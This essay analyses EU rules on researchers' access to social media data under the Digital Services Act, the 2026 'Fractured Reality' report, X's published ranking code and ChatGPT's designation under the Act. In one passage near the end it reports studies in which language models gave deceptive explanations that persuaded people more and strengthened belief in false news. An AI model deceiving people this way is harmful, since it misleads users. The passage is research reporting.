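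The reasons for refusal show how much room platforms have to interpret the law. X rejected one application in 2024 because the research would not "solely" contribute to understanding systemic risks. Meta rejected another because a disinformation detection tool built with its data would be a "derivative work", which its terms prohibit even for non-commercial purposes. Even successful applicants may receive poor data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described these as highly superficial, which makes it hard for researchers to know what to request.

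Researchers have won some of these disputes in court. In April 2024 Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, asked X for data on political debate before Germany's federal election. X refused in November, and the organisation sued in February 2025, the month of the election. The court ruled that X should have granted access, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. X then denied the organisation data on Hungary's election. A Berlin court held that the case belonged in Ireland, but the organisation won on appeal. The right to data is of limited use to researchers who must sue to enforce it when they want to report findings before people vote.

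In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first DSA fine, on X, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. It also accepted binding commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress. These cases show that the Commission will enforce the duty to give researchers public data. It could not yet enforce the duty to provide vetted access, because a platform breaches that duty only when it fails to comply with a request that a regulator has approved.

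### Trade secrets, cost and the limit to systemic risks

Companies can object that viewing records and test results reveal how their ranking works, which competitors might copy. The DSA protects trade secrets but does not let companies use them to block research. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can change how researchers get the data, for instance through a secure facility, but are not grounds for automatic refusal. This is a good compromise because researchers can measure how often people saw false posts without publishing the formula that ranked them.

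The compromise makes results harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to prevent vetted researchers from sharing data outside their team. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting a second team repeat the analysis at the same facility. Platforms have also argued that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly, but Weller noted that the same companies regularly sell such data.

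The cost to platforms is a weaker objection, because the duties apply only to very large services, which can reuse existing documentation for their data catalogues. The burden on universities and regulators is more serious. Researchers need a separate application for each platform and must meet demanding security standards, and a single Irish regulator makes most of the decisions. Universities without specialist lawyers may not apply at all. Shared secure facilities and standard contracts would reduce this burden without weakening protection of users' data.

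Article 40 also covers only research on systemic risks in the EU, though *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers based elsewhere can qualify. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, cite critics who point out that this restriction excludes much work in medicine and the humanities. It would also exclude most of the historical research that Lewandowsky and co-authors had in mind in 2020, when they compared social media posts to ancient pottery.

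For research on misinformation and elections, the requirement that data be "necessary" and "proportionate" is a bigger obstacle. Botero Arcila and colleagues argue that researchers cannot specify what they need when they don't know what a platform records or which harms they will find. A request for posts with particular hashtags, for example, would miss a false rumour that spread under different hashtags. They want regulators to allow access to system-level data, which describes how the whole platform operates over a period. To protect users' privacy, regulators could approve aggregated data first, then consider individual records once researchers have found a pattern to investigate.

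Article 40 gives researchers a right to data only from very large services, and this limit is harder to fix through interpretation. Extremist groups often thrive on smaller platforms. Extending every duty to small companies would be expensive, but a narrower right to public data would cost them less and let researchers follow a false story after a large platform removes it.

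## The 2026 report on recommender algorithms, generative AI and public research

In April 2026 the Joint Research Centre published *Fractured Reality*, which Lewandowsky co-led with the centre's Mario Scharfbillig. Like the 2020 report, it does not represent the Commission's position. Scharfbillig and colleagues want the EU to enforce its existing laws, but they doubt that enforcement will be enough while platforms earn their money from attention. They therefore want to go beyond disclosure and audits by changing how platforms make money, letting users choose who ranks their feeds, and bringing more of the infrastructure under European control.

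Part of their case is that people use social media without being happy with it. In studies, users wanted to be paid to give up social media on their own, but would pay to give it up together with their friends. Many people may therefore stay mainly because others do. This is a good reason to make it easier to leave a platform or change its feed, though it doesn't show which feed people would prefer.

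### Ranking anti-democratic posts lower

The report argues that algorithms should give less prominence to anti-democratic content. Its main evidence is a 2025 field experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, who re-ranked posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Participants who saw such posts lower in their feeds became less hostile to political opponents and felt fewer negative emotions than a control group with X's ordinary feed. Scharfbillig and colleagues compare the size of the change to three years of growth in Americans' dislike of the opposing side, but this comparison doesn't show how long the effect would last.

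In a search engine experiment across ten countries, moving low-credibility websites down the results cut engagement with misinformation by more than half. In a 2026 experiment, X's algorithm moved users' political opinions to the right, and switching it off afterwards did not reverse the shift. Facebook and Instagram users in an earlier experiment also kept the same attitudes after moving to a newest-first feed. The ranked feed may already have influenced them, so the result does not show that ranking has no effect.

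Someone would still have to decide which posts are anti-democratic. A claim that officials rigged an election, for example, undermines democracy if it is false but may help defend it if it is true. The authors suggest that national citizens' assemblies could oversee credibility ratings for websites, which platforms would use in their rankings, but they propose no equivalent for individual posts or political attitudes. An assembly would be harder for a government to control than a ministry, but it would still impose one standard on everyone. Letting users choose whether to use this kind of ranking would be safer.

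### How users would choose an algorithm

Someone who dislikes how Facebook ranks posts can leave, but loses touch with friends who stay. The report's first remedy is interoperability, which lets separate services exchange data. A user of a new social network could then follow friends who are still on Facebook, much as people with different email providers can write to each other. Other companies could also offer their own rankings of Facebook posts for users to choose from. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, already contains interoperability requirements, and the Commission must evaluate whether to extend them to social networks.

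The authors would add "in situ data rights", which let users bring an algorithm to the place where their data already sits. On Facebook, this might work as follows:

1. The user's contacts, posts and viewing history stay on Facebook's servers.
2. The user gives another operator, such as a public broadcaster, permission to rank the feed.
3. The broadcaster's algorithm runs on Facebook's servers and puts the available posts in order.
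4. Facebook displays the feed in that order until the user chooses a different operator.

Under interoperability, two companies negotiate over access, whereas an in situ right would require every operator, including Facebook, to persuade the user to grant it. The data would also stay in one place, which would avoid the uncontrolled copying seen in the Cambridge Analytica case. Privacy would still be a problem because an algorithm cannot rank friends' posts without processing them, and those friends have not chosen the operator. Regulators would need to limit what data the operator could take away.

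The authors do not fully explain how a rival operator would earn money. If Facebook keeps the advertising income, the broadcaster has costs but no revenue. If the broadcaster sells advertisements, it has the same reason as Facebook to hold people's attention. Users may also choose feeds that confirm their opinions, since the authors roughly estimate that people's choices account for more ideological segregation than the algorithm does. Letting users choose their feeds would reduce one company's power over what people see, but might not make their news more accurate or varied.

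### What published code reveals

To compare algorithms, users and regulators need to know what each one does, and publishing the code is an obvious way to tell them. X has voluntarily published much of the code behind its main feed, with a major update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited this release of about 615,000 lines. They started with the feed that users see and traced each decision back through the code, ignoring code that the current system no longer uses.

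They found 13 points at which working code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The most important gaps concern ranking. For each post, an unreleased model predicts how likely the user is to react in each of 15 ways, such as liking or replying. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get a score. All 30 weights in the published code default to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere.

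A simplified example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, while the chances for post B are 4% and 3%. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks higher. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as in figures published with X's 2023 release, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.85, so the same code ranks B higher, although B is more likely to start an argument.

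X's chatbot, Grok, makes the system harder to inspect. The code can attach 13 labels from Grok to each post, including one for political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict that. But the system can also record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user receives. The release does not show whether X has turned this feature on or what X does with the records. The release also omits Grok's instructions and its definitions of labels such as "spam".

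Researchers can still use the published code to decide what to ask for. The blue checkmark used to mark accounts whose identity Twitter had verified, but X now sells it to subscribers. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for other users. The 2025 code no longer applies these boosts, but the ranking model still receives the author's verification status. A vetted researcher could ask X to score matching posts with and without the checkmark. The DSA does not mention source code, but its rules on vetted access do not exclude it.

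Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev's 2021 compromise still looks sound given this evidence. It would let companies keep their code secret but require them to explain its effects. Researchers would still need data to check the explanations. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, cite a test of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed them, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos".

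### Taxing attention and charging for harm

Scharfbillig and colleagues discuss a tax on digital advertising, meant to weaken platforms' incentive to hold users' attention. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a rate of 50% on revenue above $500 million. A company with $2.5 billion in advertising revenue would pay $1 billion. The tax would make subscriptions more attractive, although Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that some users could not afford them. A platform that kept advertising would still earn more by holding people for longer, but the gain would be half what it was before the tax.

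The authors would also vary the tax according to how much harmful content a platform shows people. They compare this to taxing a factory on the toxicity of its waste as well as the amount. Auditors would examine a representative sample of content, as financial auditors sample transactions, and estimate the share that contained disinformation, other harmful material or legal violations.

Suppose auditors draw 10,000 views at random and judge 3% of them to be views of false content. The 95% margin of sampling error is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.33 percentage points. If the judgements are correct, the platform's true figure is probably between 2.67% and 3.33%. To make this calculation, auditors would need to draw the sample themselves. They would also need exposure data, because a random sample of posts would give a post that nobody saw the same weight as one that millions saw.

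The margin of sampling error does not include reviewers' mistakes in judging what is false. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the views of false content but also mark 1% of the views of accurate content as false. A result of 3% would then correspond to a true figure of about 2.2%, well outside the range above. A larger sample would not correct this. If one viral video accounted for 0.5% of all views, a disputed ruling on it would change the result by half a percentage point, more than the margin of sampling error.

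The authors say that such a charge need not involve regulating speech, provided that lawmakers define "harmful" very carefully. This is hard to accept, because a platform that pays more when officials or auditors classify its content as harmful has a financial reason to remove that content, even when it is legal. An ordinary advertising tax avoids this problem because it does not depend on what people say.

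Existing audits would also be a poor basis for the charge. Solarova and colleagues examined the first DSA audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and too little technical depth in the assessment of AI systems. The auditors had followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing and works best for systems that change slowly. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and observing how the algorithm responds, which would improve audits of recommender algorithms but would not show what real people saw. Sampled estimates are already worth publishing as evidence about a platform, but they are not yet reliable enough to set its tax.

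Scharfbillig and colleagues also describe a market in which speakers pledge money that their claims are true and lose it if a jury of users or citizens finds a claim false. In one experiment, people who earned money for sharing interesting headlines shared more false ones than true ones. When participants could instead vouch for a headline's accuracy, they shared considerably more true ones. The authors recommend starting with a voluntary trial and acknowledge that wealthy speakers might simply accept the losses.

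### Who owns the platforms

The 2026 report gives European control much more weight than the 2020 report did. The authors call digital sovereignty "the enabling condition" for their other proposals, because companies outside the EU own most of the large platforms. They cite an analysis of more than 18 billion tweets that found the quality of information on Twitter fell sharply in the five months after the company changed hands in October 2022. They also note that when French prosecutors were investigating whether X had manipulated its algorithm, X refused to give them data and called the case politically motivated.

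Before the report appeared, Lewandowsky said in an interview with Economic.bg, *The battle with AI generated content is about to be lost*, that "public control and accountability" over algorithms "can only be achieved by digital sovereignty". "Only" is too strong, since the Commission has fined X under the DSA without owning any part of it. The French case shows that a foreign company can resist and delay, but a European company that sold advertising would have the same commercial reasons to hold people's attention and keep its data private. Scharfbillig and colleagues themselves warn that Europe might recreate the same problems.

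For this reason they favour decentralised networks, such as those behind Mastodon and Bluesky, in which different apps share an open technical standard and no single company owns the content. Public bodies would post on these networks as well as on the big platforms, and governments would use their purchasing power to support European technology. Decentralisation would make it harder for one owner to tilt political debate. It could also hinder some research, because no single company would have a complete record of what people saw that a regulator could demand.

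### A "CERN for Data and Democracy"

Scharfbillig and colleagues argue that research cannot keep up with platforms, partly because companies keep most of their data private and Europe's research capacity is scattered. They propose a "CERN for Data and Democracy" to study platforms continuously and on an industrial scale. It would also investigate alternatives to today's social media, AI and virtual worlds, including new recommender algorithms and markets in which users could choose between them. In 2020, Lewandowsky and co-authors had also used CERN as a comparison for a social network built for research.

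They give the idea only a few sentences and do not set a budget, name a funder or explain who would choose the research. They also do not say whether the institute could compel companies to provide data. The comparison with CERN fails on this point, because physicists there built a collider that produces their data, while researchers who study YouTube need records that Google holds. Without new powers, the institute would have to apply for data under Article 40 like any university.

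Even so, the institute could usefully run a shared secure facility for vetted researchers and keep a permanent record of changes to feeds, so that each new team would not have to reconstruct them. But a single publicly funded institute might become the main route to platform data, which would give whoever controlled its budget influence over which questions researchers could study. Universities and charities should therefore keep their own right to apply for data.

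### What Lewandowsky says about generative AI

Lewandowsky told Economic.bg that chatbots can both spread and counter misinformation. They can write messages that exploit a person's particular vulnerabilities, but they are also "very successful" at changing people's minds about conspiracy theories. He studied the use of tailored messages in politics with Almog Simchon and Matthew Edwards in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative AI* (2024). Scharfbillig and colleagues cite the paper among the evidence that political microtargeting has a "limited but replicable impact". AI models have improved greatly since then, so the paper's experiments are better evidence that tailoring can work than of how well it works now.

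Later research suggests that AI can persuade people at the expense of accuracy. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of 466,000 AI-generated claims in which more persuasive messages tended to be less accurate. In another experiment, deceptive explanations from a language model persuaded people more than honest ones and strengthened their belief in false news. The problem therefore extends beyond targeted advertising. Restricting the use of personal data would not be enough, because a falsehood can persuade people without being tailored to them.

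The report also warns of an "illusion of knowledge". Language models generate text by predicting likely continuations, so a fluent answer can be wrong and still leave people feeling informed. The report goes too far in saying that these models, unlike human experts, do not admit ignorance. Current models sometimes decline to answer, although some still guess often. The concern remains, because readers cannot tell from fluency alone whether an answer is a guess.

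The authors find little evidence that generative AI has been decisive in recent elections. They cite a study of 50 democracies that held national elections in 2024, 80% of which had at least one incident involving political use of generative AI. The figure doesn't measure how many votes this use changed, and the study defined incidents broadly enough to include harmless uses.

Scharfbillig and colleagues also see democratic uses for AI. It could summarise thousands of citizens' comments on a proposed law, or show where opposing groups agree. In one study, Grok and another AI system, Perplexity, checked facts accurately enough to be useful, though less accurately than professionals. Scharfbillig and colleagues want the EU to support European models that are open about their training data, such as EuroLLM-22B, an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages. Open models let researchers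 examine the software, but do not show what people ask a chatbot or how its answers affect them.

### Whether the rules reach chatbots

In the report and the interview, Lewandowsky makes only a few, general explicit demands about AI. Scharfbillig and colleagues hold chatbot providers responsible for their design choices. They call for transparent and ethical use of data, better safeguards against harmful output, and tests of how models affect society. They do not call for independent audits of chatbots or for researchers to have access to chatbot conversations. They want authorities and authorised researchers to have better access to data during crises. The passage on this mentions both social media and AI, but the measures they describe mainly concern platforms.

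Lewandowsky would probably want researchers to have the same access to chatbots as to platforms, though this is an inference. Researchers can put questions to a chatbot themselves, but only the company knows what millions of people ask and what answers they receive. On social media, researchers can collect public posts, whereas most chatbot conversations are private. These conversations can also reveal more about a person than a record of viewed posts, so researchers should start with aggregated figures, such as how often people ask about voting and how often the answers are wrong.

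EU law has begun to provide for this. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers users' queries, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, so in early December 2026 researchers could not yet use Article 40 to obtain ChatGPT's data.

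It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that audits and data access will apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. An answer about a candidate is clearly covered if ChatGPT searches the web for it, but coverage is less certain if ChatGPT relies on what it learned in training, and the user may not notice the difference.

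Unlike ChatGPT, Grok comes under the DSA because it is part of X. It was already under investigation when the Commission designated ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Article 40 does not cover a standalone chatbot that the Commission has not designated, however persuasive or inaccurate its answers are.
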